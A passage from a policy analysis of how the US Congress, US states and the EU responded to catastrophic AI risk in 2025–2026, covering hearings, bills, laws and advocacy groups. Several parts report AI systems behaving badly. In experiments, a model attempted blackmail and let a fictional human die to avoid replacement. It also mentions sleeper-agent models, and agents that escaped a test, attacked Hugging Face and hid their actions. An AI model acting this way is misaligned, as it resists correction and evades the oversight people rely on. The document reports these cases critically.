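| John Moolenaar (R), chairman | Chip smuggling, export controls | No |
| Raja Krishnamoorthi (D) | Chinese models, chips, rogue AI | Yes |
| André Carson (D) | Propaganda and deepfakes | No |
| Darin LaHood (R) | Whether to block state AI laws | No |
| Neal Dunn (R) | An AI model that resists shutdown | Yes |
| Seth Moulton (D) | International rules for military AI | Indirectly |
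| Dusty Johnson (R) | Data centres, safety against speed | Indirectly |
| Ritchie Torres (D) | Energy and chips | Superintelligence, as a prize |
| Ashley Hinson (R) | Espionage, work with allies | No |
| Shontel Brown (D) | Jobs and training | No |
| Zach Nunn (R) | Chinese military AI, cyberattacks | No |
| Jill Tokuda (D) | Budget cuts, energy, loss of control | Yes |
| Nathaniel Moran (R) | Energy, AI that does AI research | Yes |
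| Ro Khanna (D) | Compulsory safety checks, jobs | Indirectly |

On a strict count, four members raised loss of control. On a generous count, eight said something related to it or to superintelligence. Torres fits only the generous count. He said that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century, and he wanted to pursue it with the urgency of the Manhattan Project, but he didn't mention losing control of it. The hearing is also a small test of the analyst's web search, which found Krishnamoorthi, Tokuda and Moran but missed Dunn.

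Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight machines that have escaped their control. He told the committee that the clip showed a form of AGI, that no AI should be released until it was known to be safe, and that he was working on a bill to require AGI to be aligned with human values. In the same passage, he said that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI and would use it to spy on and suppress Americans. He presented uncontrolled AI and AI controlled by Beijing as a single danger, although they are different dangers that call for different remedies.

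Dunn, a Florida Republican, had read in Clark's newsletter about an experiment in which Anthropic's own model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. The model found emails revealing that it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair, and in some runs it tried to blackmail him. Dunn asked whether he should be worried. Clark said no, because companies do this research and publish it, and suggested that Chinese models, which nobody was studying as closely, were the greater danger. Dunn then asked if a model could behave well for six months and then change. He said he was not sure he felt much better after Clark replied that Anthropic had shown it was possible to build such a "sleeper agent", and that a team would need about a month to check a single model for one.

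The most direct question about loss of control got no answer at the hearing. Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their AI systems, and whether a loss of control by any country, including the United States, could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. By then she had used most of her five minutes on budget cuts and the energy demands of AI companies, so she asked the witnesses to reply in writing.

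Moran, a Texas Republican, said he understood that AI systems would soon do their own research and development and solve problems in ways that people sometimes can't control. He asked how the United States could make the most of this while keeping Chinese systems from doing the same. Clark warned that nobody would want an AI that occasionally attempts blackmail to design its successor. Beall said that danger begins once a system can build its own successors, and Moran agreed that this was a critical red line. He then repeated that America had to win the race, which left unclear whether he thought the country should stop at that line or reach it first.

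Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said that the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues. He then asked where to put data centres and whether too much emphasis on safety would slow the country down. Clark compared safety to airbags, which helped carmakers sell more cars, but Mahnken said the risk of going too slowly was real and that he worried about it more. Fear of advanced AI had made Johnson want to go faster, which is not the response that most people who warn about the risk want.

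Observers disagreed about how encouraging the hearing was. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, a newsletter published that week, found a level of understanding that would have been "unthinkable just months ago", but acknowledged that spring 2023 had felt like a turning point too. *Congress Asks Better Questions* described most of the talk as rhetoric about beating China, with some excellent questions mixed in. They were making different comparisons, since four members out of 14 is a lot compared with what Congress had said before but still a minority of those present. The committee exists to study China, so the hearing alone can't show that members elsewhere would frame the risk in the same way, though the analyst's search suggests that many do.

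### A roundtable and a run of letters

On April 16, 2026, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on AI and American power with company executives and academics. Representative Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked if anyone on the panel believed that the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report on the website of Representative Dave Min, a California Democrat.

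The other seven members quoted in the report talked about very different things. James Walkinshaw worried about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, and William Timmons about AI-generated pornography of real people. Yassamin Ansari brought up energy use, the climate and the war with Iran. John McGuire feared that a military AI might refuse a lethal order on moral grounds. That is a fear of AI disobeying the people in charge of it, though many people who worry about loss of control would worry more about an AI that obeyed every order. Maxwell Frost predicted that the house would be "on fire" in ten years if Congress set no rules, and Burlison compared one company's automated factories to *Star Trek*.

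Min said he feared "a revolution on our hands" if Congress did not prepare for AI's effects on people in their districts. Mathur labeled him critical of AI because of this sentence. His office later sent NOTUS a statement that also praised the technology. Min was talking about voters' anger, though his words are dramatic enough that a careless classifier could count them as a reference to catastrophic risk.

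Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, told Crane that he didn't think AI was going to kill anyone, but that the government should still seriously fund AI safety research. A count of mentions would give Crane's question and Atkinson's answer equal weight.

Members' letters to the government are more uniform, and most are about hacking. The longest is dated May 13, 2026 and has 35 signatures from the House, 19 Republican and 16 Democratic. Representative Latta's office (2026) published the letter, which asks the National Cyber Director to coordinate a response to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched when Anthropic announced the model in April.

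Most of the seven requests concern the practical work of finding, reporting and fixing such flaws, but the sixth was for agencies to monitor AI models for sudden jumps in their ability to hack, to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to do AI research, including developing successor models. Moran, who signed the letter, had asked about the last of these at the 2025 hearing. The signatories wrote that agencies should be able to respond regardless of how quickly one expects AI to advance, so a member could sign without believing that AGI was near.

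A search for "superintelligence" or "loss of control" would miss the letter because it uses neither term, though it deals with weapons of mass destruction and with AI that builds better AI. Only five of its 35 signatories were among the 21 people on the analyst's list. Adding the other 30 would more than double the list, but some of them may have signed mainly because they were worried about banks and power stations. It seems fair to count the letter, at least in part, as engagement with catastrophic misuse, but it is weak evidence of concern about loss of control.

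Three other letters have a similar focus:

- In December 2025, as Senator Hassan's office (2025) records, senators wrote to the National Cyber Director after Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its AI to attack 30 organisations with little human help.
- A letter on the website of the Senate Democrats asks the Department of Homeland Security for a plan to deal with AI-enabled hacking by July 1, 2026.
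- On June 26, 2026, according to Senator Budd's office (2026), the senator wrote to two White House officials about reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had received orders to stop publishing the results of its tests on frontier models. The centre is the government body that evaluates such models.

Budd's letter is especially relevant to catastrophic risk, because Congress can hardly judge dangers that the government's own testers are not allowed to describe. The first two letters fit a pattern of members writing about things that have already happened. An office can ask specific questions about a cyberattack or a list of unpatched flaws, while loss of control was still a prediction.

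### Who gets members talking

Advocates prompt much of this talk. Beall spoke at both the 2025 hearing and the 2026 roundtable. At the hearing he told the committee that there were two races, one with China for commercial advantage and the other "humanity against time" as companies approached superintelligence. He asked for a classified programme to test models for loss of control. Tokuda cited his testimony when she raised the subject, and her question put her on the analyst's list. Beall's organisation encourages legislators to speak and also runs the tracker Segerie cites, which counts how many do. The count can still be accurate, but its growth partly reflects the efforts of groups like the AI Policy Network.

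Companies prompt members too. Krishnamoorthi asked about a second Anthropic experiment, in which a model let a fictional human die to avoid being replaced. He also mentioned that Clark had told him in an earlier meeting how well Claude could guess what was missing from Clark's diary. Three of the four members who raised loss of control drew on something that one of the two organisations had published or said. Most technical subjects reach legislatures this way, and the members' concern can still be sincere. The pattern suggests that more members would discuss the risk if more people explained it to them, which is Segerie's main argument.

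ControlAI, a campaign group that wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, has made the most ambitious attempt to do so. By its own account, it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025 and helped citizens send over 195,000 messages to elected officials. These figures are better evidence of the group's effort than of its effect on legislators. The group doesn't separate members from their staff, or say how many people sent the messages. If every message had gone to Congress, each member would have received an average of about 365. An office would notice that many, but one person could easily inflate the count by writing repeatedly.

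ControlAI's Canadian campaign offers a clearer link between campaigning and legislators' actions. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports that one employee, Samuel Buteau, worked alone on the Canadian Parliament, brought together members from several parties who publicly signed the group's statement, and set off a series of hearings on the risks of superintelligence. Segerie is an ally who wants others to copy the campaign, so he has reason to credit Buteau generously. But signatures and hearings are public acts, and they show more engagement than a count of briefings can. If one person can put superintelligence on a parliament's agenda, its members were probably silent before partly because nobody had asked them to discuss it.

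### Speeches in 33 parliaments

Canada is one of the 33 countries in the study by Chueri and Törnberg, along with the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, India, Brazil and most of the larger EU members. Speeches mentioning AI or automation rose from 1.06% to 1.70% of the total, and a growing share of them were about work.

Speeches that mentioned AI but weren't about work also rose, from about 0.87% of all speeches to 1.13%, so work accounted for roughly 60% of the overall increase. Over the whole period, the word search found about 14,100 speeches that were not about AI and work, or only around 11 a month in each parliament. These include any about catastrophe, along with speeches about deepfakes, privacy, schools and weapons, and those about ordinary automation that the broad search picked up.

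Chueri and Törnberg did not record how many of these speeches dealt with catastrophic risk, which could account for a large part of the 1.13% or almost none of it. The 1.13% is only an approximate upper limit, because a speech about both unemployment and extinction would count under work.

The study probably missed some engagement because it covered only full sittings of lower houses and single-chamber legislatures. It left out committee hearings, where legislators usually take up technical subjects first, so the remarks of all 14 members at the June 2025 hearing would not be counted. It also left out the US Senate, where all three members whom Segerie considers champions sit. Full sittings better show whether an issue has become part of ordinary political argument, and by that measure AI as a whole was still a minor subject in early 2026.

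Parliamentary debate about AI and work gives some idea of how legislators approach AI in general. Of the responses that speakers proposed, 55.2% involved promoting or investing in AI, compared with 21.8% that involved regulating or restricting it. The proposed regulation mostly concerned familiar interests, and its largest topic was copyright and the protection of creative work and the media. When speakers described a threat, 53.1% of the content was about lost jobs and income, and another 14.8% was about falling behind in the AI economy, which is a reason to want more AI.

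Parties in government were somewhat more likely than opposition parties to present AI as an opportunity and to favour investment, even after the researchers controlled for ideology, country and year. Governing parties may also talk less about catastrophic risk, since ministers who have promised growth from AI have an obvious reason to say little about how it could go wrong. If so, most of the speeches expressing worry would come from the politicians with the least power to act on it. The American evidence fits this only loosely, because Dunn, Moran, Crane and Hawley were all Republicans, and their party controlled Congress in 2025 and 2026.

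## Has legislators' attention turned into law?

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law requiring frontier AI developers to guard against a catastrophe. California, New York and the European Union had each passed one, and the White House had issued an order on testing. Over a few days in September 2026, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action, and they had half a dozen proposals to choose from.

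### September 2026

The most drastic proposal, Bernie Sanders' bill against superintelligence, came before the panic. He announced it on September 3, five days before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. Sanders pointed to that summer's attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. OpenAI agents had escaped from a test, carried out the attack and tried to hide what they were doing.

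After Coxon's post, Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session of Congress on AI, and by the end of the week Solender reported that dozens of members, mostly Democrats, wanted urgent action. Attention soon settled on a bill that Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz and John Thune, both Republicans, were already drafting. Thune was the majority leader and Cruz chaired the Commerce Committee, so the bill had unusually powerful backers. According to sources quoted in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026), it was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Cruz said it would deal with "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", which suggests that he was thinking more about misuse than loss of control.

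The draft was not public, but some of its contents leaked. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the senators were debating a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and the commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was meeting it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. These details came from a Senate aide and a lobbyist during negotiations, so the three senators may not have agreed to them.

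In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow the pace at which they make their models more capable, according to AFP's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed within hours. House Speaker Mike Johnson replied that companies that wanted to slow down should do so themselves. On September 14 President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

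By the middle of the month, members could choose between proposals that differed enormously in ambition.

| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Senate draft | Klobuchar (D), Cruz (R), Thune (R) | Impose a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, override state AI laws |
| Frontier Act | Reps. Obernolte (R) and Trahan (D) | Make large developers publish safety frameworks that cover catastrophic risk, override state laws on AI development for three years |
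| Federal testing programme | Sens. Hawley (R) and Blumenthal (D) | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers that include loss of control |
| House kill-switch bill | Reps. Lieu (D) and Moran (R) | Require a way to shut down powerful models, let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown |
| Senate kill-switch bill | Sen. Kennedy (R) | Require a kill switch that companies control, not the government |
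| Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act | Sen. Sanders (I), Rep. Casar (D) | Ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI until a new agency has rules in place, imprison violators for up to 20 years |

Hawley and Blumenthal pressed the leadership for a vote. In a letter obtained by Solender (2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*), they wrote that "swarms" of rogue AI agents had removed any doubt about the damage such systems could do, and that industry-led testing was not enough. Kennedy planned to ask the Senate to pass the proposal for a company-controlled kill switch by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. He doubted that anything larger could pass before the election. On September 16, eight days after Coxon resigned, Everett and Gold (2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*) judged that the chance had essentially gone.

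The Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune talks lasted a little longer. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports, citing Cruz and Klobuchar, that the talks were at a standstill by September 29 and that there would be no committee action before the election. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until the weeks between the election and the new Congress, and that he was "frustrated by that". On the day a voluntary accord was signed, Cruz also blocked a bill to create an AI safety board.

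### What stopped the bills

The lack of concern was clearest among political leaders. Trump denied that there was a danger, and Speaker Johnson said that technology companies' fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in any depth at their policy lunch on September 15, a week after Coxon's post. Johnson also argued that a moratorium would lose the United States its lead over China, but this is an objection to a remedy and only weak evidence of how concerned he was.

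In the Senate, the main obstacle was disagreement over remedies. Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune took catastrophic risk seriously enough to spend weeks drafting a bill, but they could not agree on a text that both parties would support. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was outside the negotiations, but a bill needed goodwill from the committee's Democrats to count as bipartisan. Cantwell wanted strong federal standards and independent testing, and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. In *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026) was already predicting a "rocky road" on September 11 because senators differed over how far to go.

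State laws matter because a federal bill can remove protections as well as add them. Companies would rather follow one national rule than fifty state ones, but a weak federal law that overrides California's could leave developers with fewer duties than they had before. Some AI safety advocates opposed the Frontier Act for this reason, even though it names catastrophic risk.

Both parties were also divided internally. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) had described a split in June between Democrats who preferred to compromise with Republicans and those who wanted sweeping rules. Among Republicans, Thom Tillis of North Carolina rejected Trump's word "hoax" but wanted the industry to work out how to regulate itself first, with Congress perhaps writing some of the results into law, while Hawley wanted the government to do the testing. Touchberry (2026) described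 these positions as "all over the map" in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*.

Party control mattered most in the House, where the Speaker largely decides what reaches the floor. In the Senate most bills need 60 votes, so neither party could have passed one alone. Democrats also had a reason to wait, because many of them expected to win in November, and a party that expects to write the law in January has less to gain from a compromise in September. But Hakeem Jeffries, who led the House Democrats, said on television that lawmakers needed to "act urgently", as ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026) reported.

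Congress was short of time, though partly by choice. The House had only four working days left before a six-week recess, and John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, cited the tight schedule and other priorities. But Johnson made time that week for a bill on data centres, and he could have called members back, as Luna had asked. AFP also describes a longer-term problem, which is that AI touches national security, jobs, energy and consumer protection, so several committees have a claim on any serious bill and they seldom act together.

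Legislation faced more than one obstacle in September. If Johnson and Trump had been as worried as Luna, the House would probably have stayed in session, but the senators would still have been arguing about state laws.

### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers on November 3 and will be able to compel witnesses to testify once they take control on January 3, 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists the inquiries that members have promised. Its headings include AI companies, chips, data centres, surveillance and Elon Musk's businesses, so inquiries into catastrophic risk will compete for time with those into several other complaints about technology.

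AI safety also became an issue in the contest to lead the Senate. On November 19 John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to the two candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, complaining that the Senate was "acting too slowly" and asking for a plan ready on the first day (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He wanted outside evaluation of AI models and measures against cyberattacks and biological risk. He also asked colleagues to consider banning "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, because such systems might advance beyond human control. A ban would go further than most of the September bills, but Hickenlooper only suggested considering one, and his letter gave as much space to jobs, energy bills and farmers' water as to these risks.

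Van Hollen replied within days with a plan that includes compulsory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, liability for the risks they create, and a joint committee of the House and Senate (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Candidates for party leader promise what their colleagues want to hear, so the plan is decent evidence that Democratic senators cared about AI safety in November. We can't tell from it which parts would survive a negotiation with Republicans.

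Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona had already proposed a special committee in September, and Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for one on the day the talks stalled (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Such a committee would help with the problem of scattered committees, but it is less certain to concentrate on catastrophe. The remit Gallego's office published covers national security, workers, children, privacy, civil rights, elections, infrastructure and energy. In late November Senate Democrats were still debating how to proceed, the Associated Press reported in *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

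The election removes Johnson's control of the House schedule, but two other obstacles remain. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats, so they would need at least four Republican votes to reach 60. Trump can also veto whatever passes, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

Meanwhile the outgoing Congress was close to passing a different kind of AI law. In July, members had moved to amend the annual defence bill with three measures restricting exports of chip technology to China (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On November 23, after Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, Jeffries demanded "ironclad" export controls (Parks 2026, *Jeffries wants NDAA to include ‘ironclad export control’ with Jensen Huang back*). Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking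 Committee, endorsed the measures for the first time on December 3 (Political Wire 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal 2026) reported that Scott's was the last approval needed, and that the main measure would stop Nvidia from selling its Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

The chip measures could slow frontier AI development in China, and some people who fear catastrophe support them for that reason. But they place no safety duty on any American developer. They fit the pattern of the June 2025 hearing, where most members treated AI mainly as a contest with China. They also weaken the excuse that Congress had no time, because members from both parties could legislate on AI within months when they agreed on the remedy and had a bill that Congress passes every year to attach it to.

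### Laws and orders elsewhere

Developers of the most capable models already have legal duties, because other governments acted first.

| Measure | Takes effect | What it asks of developers | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish and follow a similar plan, report safety incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
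| EU AI Act, rules for the largest models | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Test models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep models secure | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US executive order | June 2026 | Voluntarily give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release | None |

California's law, passed a year after the governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, is unusually explicit. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human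 oversight, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control. The law therefore covers both misuse and loss of control, and it includes disasters far smaller than the mass death that most people mean by a catastrophe.

The law works mostly by requiring disclosure. A large developer must describe how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and the state can fine it for breaking its own published plan. A company with a weak plan can comply by following that plan. The law also requires regular summaries of the risks from models that a company uses only internally. This matters because the escapes of summer 2026 happened during testing, not in products on sale.

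Those escapes also show a limit of the reporting rule. Under California's definition, loss of control of a model is a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. It could still qualify under a separate clause on models that deceive their developers to get around monitoring, but only if it also showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and a lawyer could argue for or against that.

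New York's law was stronger when the legislature passed it in June 2025, because it would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's, though New York's sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and creates an office to oversee developers.

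The EU's rules are the most demanding of the four. They presume that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and they require its developer to reduce the risk as well as describe it. The Act defines systemic risk broadly, but developers who sign the code of practice that the European Commission endorsed in 2025 must always examine four kinds: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers, demand changes, and restrict or recall a model. Six weeks later, the US senators were debating a similar power.

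By December 2026 the Commission had held these powers for only four months, so it is too early to say how firmly it will use them. The AI Act also covers products as varied as hiring software and toys, so it isn't evidence that most EU legislators feared human extinction.

As written, the American order is the weakest. It sets up a voluntary framework and disclaims any intention to license models. The government introduced the resulting security review in early August, but AFP found its terms unclear, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how thoroughly the review covers catastrophic risk.

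In practice the government has done more than the order suggests. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, and OpenAI limited the first release of another model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing. If so, the administration that mocked fears of AI has also taken one of the strongest actions against a frontier model anywhere, which a count of laws would not include. But officials can drop an informal arrangement as easily as they adopted it, and companies cannot plan for rules they have not seen.

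### Does attention fade, or wait for its moment?

Two old theories in political science make different predictions about what follows a month like September 2026. The economist Anthony Downs set out the first in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), an essay on why Americans' interest in the environment might not last. His "issue-attention cycle" has five stages. First, experts worry about a problem that the public ignores. Second, an event alarms the public, which is confident that the problem can be solved quickly. Third, people realise how much a solution would cost, and that some of them benefit from the problem. Fourth, interest declines as people become discouraged or bored, or as another issue draws their attention. Fifth, the problem gets only occasional bursts of attention, although any agencies and programmes created while interest was high usually survive.

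Downs thought this would happen to problems that directly harm only a minority, arise from arrangements benefiting a majority or a powerful few, and are not exciting enough to hold the public's interest. Catastrophic AI risk meets the first two conditions, since it had harmed almost nobody by 2026 and the technology behind it was making a great deal of money. Whether it meets the third is less clear, because new AI incidents kept occurring.

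Attention in 2023 followed the cycle closely. *Top Democrat Chuck Schumer calls A.I. a ‘moment of revolution’* (Jalonick, 2023) reported that Schumer, then majority leader, used that phrase and promised "exceedingly ambitious" legislation. Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer* reported that the group was confident after three closed briefings for senators, and that Schumer predicted a legislative package within "months". The package had still not arrived three years later.

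The second wave fits Downs's pattern less well. Confidence and arguments about cost appeared in the same week in September 2026, and Johnson warned about China before most members had read a bill. Attention was still high in late November, when candidates for Senate leader were competing over their plans for AI. But only eleven weeks had passed, and the decline Downs described can take years.

The political scientist John Kingdon offered a different account in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He argued that a law becomes likely when officials notice a problem, specialists have a proposal ready, and the political situation allows action, all at the same time. In his view, these conditions develop more or less separately. Such "policy windows" are short, and people who have promoted a proposal for years try to attach it to whatever problem or political change comes along.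 OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, used the term the day after Coxon's resignation, writing that "the AI policy window is open, for now".

In Kingdon's terms, the problem was present in September 2026 but the politics were not. There were, if anything, too many proposals, and several predated the panic. More than two years earlier, a bipartisan group of senators had published a framework for overseeing frontier models, described in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* from Senator Reed's office. The Senate lacked a single proposal that specialists in both parties had already debated and accepted. The chip controls had reached that stage, with sponsors, a text and a place in the defence bill months before the row over Nvidia's chief executive gave Jeffries a reason to demand them.

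Kingdon's theory explains the episode better, but it would fit any outcome, because we judge whether its three conditions came together by whether a law passed. The new Congress offers a fairer test because the two theories predict different things. Kingdon would expect a change of majority to open another window early in 2027, with the best chance for a bill that already has support in both parties. If Downs is right and the cycle has moved on, members will mention AI risk less as the year goes on and the costs of regulation become clearer, even if nothing has passed. McDaniel (2026) reported in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that willingness to regulate had widened but that regulation might not come quickly, which is compatible with both theories.

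### Waiting for a disaster

Some people who want stricter rules expect them only after an AI system does serious and visible harm. The history of safety regulation supports this expectation. More than 1,500 people died on the *Titanic* in 1912, and the first international convention on safety at sea followed in 1914. In 1937 a toxic medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed about 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. A collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon in 1956 helped bring about the Federal Aviation Agency. Solender writes that crises are also the most common occasion for the parties in today's Congress to cooperate. With his 2023 plan, Schumer tried to act on AI before a crisis, and 6abc's *Schumer unveils new AI framework as Congress wades into regulatory space* called this a relatively new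 approach for a body that usually reacts to problems as they appear.

The objection is that a shock leads to rules only where people are already prepared to see it as a reason for them. Kingdon argued that a crisis rarely puts a subject on the agenda by itself, and usually does so by reinforcing an existing worry. In the case of the drug law, a bill to strengthen the old rules had been before Congress since 1933, so when the poisonings came, legislators had a text to amend and officials who could explain what had gone wrong. Without that preparation or enough agreement, even a terrible event can change little. In December 2012 a gunman murdered 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, and four months later a proposal to expand background checks on gun buyers fell six votes short in the Senate.

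The attack on Hugging Face partly supports the objection. Sanders cited it as grounds for a ban, Hawley and Blumenthal cited it as grounds for federal testing, and Trump still called the danger a hoax. The attack had been public for weeks before the September panic, which began when one researcher resigned. Legislators responded more readily to a person they could understand than to an intrusion that took some technical knowledge to interpret.

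But the attack killed nobody, so it is a poor guide to how Congress would respond to a disaster that did. An engineered outbreak with thousands of victims would be much harder to dismiss, and Johnson might well find the time. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. The history of drug and aviation safety suggests that disasters get laws passed, but that the content of those laws depends on earlier work. An unprepared legislature may respond to a disaster with a bad law, or with a good one years late.

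California, New York and the EU all passed rules on catastrophic risk before any AI disaster had happened, which weakens the case for waiting. Their laws are modest compared with the rules for airlines or drug companies, and perhaps only a disaster would produce anything as strict. Learning from disaster is grim but workable with most technologies, because people can survive the first accident and correct the rules. The people most worried about losing control of AI doubt that anyone would be able to correct the rules after the first serious failure.

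## What have think tanks and advocacy groups done?

Think tanks and advocacy groups do much of the preparatory work that legislators draw on in a crisis. They draft proposals, brief officials and supply witnesses for hearings. Some, such as CeSIA and ControlAI, work only on the dangers of AI. Others, such as RAND and Brookings in the United States or Bruegel and Chatham House in Europe, advise governments on many subjects and were doing so long before chatbots became a concern.

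A single total of new specialist groups and established think tanks working on frontier AI risk would be misleading. People found and fund a specialist group because they are worried about the risk, but ministers may never have heard of the group. When an established think tank takes up the subject, officials who already read its work learn about the risk. The total could grow quickly even if every established think tank ignored the subject.

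### How many specialists are there?

Segerie's figure of about 45 non-technical organisations and 500 people comes from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). "Non-technical" covers policy, governance and advocacy. McAleese counted another 600 or so people doing technical research. He searched for organisations using Google and an AI research tool, visited their websites, and estimated how many full-time staff at each worked on AI safety. His summary gives 49 organisations and 500 people, but his table lists 45 organisations with 489.

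The list is more varied than its label suggests. Sorted by type of organisation, it looks like this:

| Type | Organisations | Full-time staff | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bodies | 3 | 85 | European AI Office, UK AI Security Institute |
| AI companies | 2 | 20 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Donors | 1 | 15 | Open Philanthropy |
| Institutes that study AI and society broadly | 5 | 80 | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Ada Lovelace Institute |
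| All others | 34 | 289 | Centre for the Governance of AI, Pause AI, ControlAI |

Only the last row resembles what most people would call specialist groups, so the number of people may be nearer 300 than 500. McAleese credited the Leverhulme Centre with 25 staff, but a researcher there commented that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to the risks from very advanced AI. Other commenters thought he had missed dozens of organisations. The AI Policy Network, whose witness prompted Tokuda's question at the June 2025 hearing, isn't on the list. The field is also very young, since 20 of the 45 entries date from 2023 or later.

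Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, counted people working on AI governance in the United States for his 2025 series *An Activist View of AI Governance*. He searched websites and LinkedIn profiles and sorted people mainly by job title, counting a "policy analyst" as a researcher and a "government relations associate" as an advocate. He left out technical researchers, government employees and most professors. He found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

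Green-Lowe's American total of 258 is more than half of McAleese's total for the whole world, even though McAleese included government bodies, so McAleese probably missed many people. The two also disagree about individual organisations. For example, McAleese counts five staff at the Center on Long-Term Risk, while Green-Lowe counts 12. Outsiders can't easily tell whose count is closer because Green-Lowe did not publish his list of names.

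Green-Lowe thinks the field has its priorities backwards. He compares researchers to surveyors on a building site. A crew of a thousand carpenters benefits greatly from one surveyor, but if there are only two people on the site, both should be putting up walls. Similarly, he argues, AI policy research helps mostly by making advocates more effective, so it achieves little when there are hardly any advocates. Researchers sometimes brief officials themselves. Green-Lowe assumes they spend a tenth of their time on this and are half as effective as professional advocates, which still leaves a ratio of research to advocacy of nearly three to one.

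His argument assumes that the field already knows what to ask for, which the events of September 2026 support only in part. Congress had plenty of proposals, and more advocates would have helped senators agree on one only if they had all pressed for the same thing. Segerie also sees this weakness, and thinks AI safety groups should settle on a shared demand, as the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons did with hundreds of organisations.

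Very few people do this work in any one place. Segerie guesses that about five people in France meet policymakers and journalists to discuss frontier AI risks. To his knowledge, fewer than five of the core AI safety organisations spend any time on the United Nations, apart from the Global Dialogue.

### What established think tanks have published

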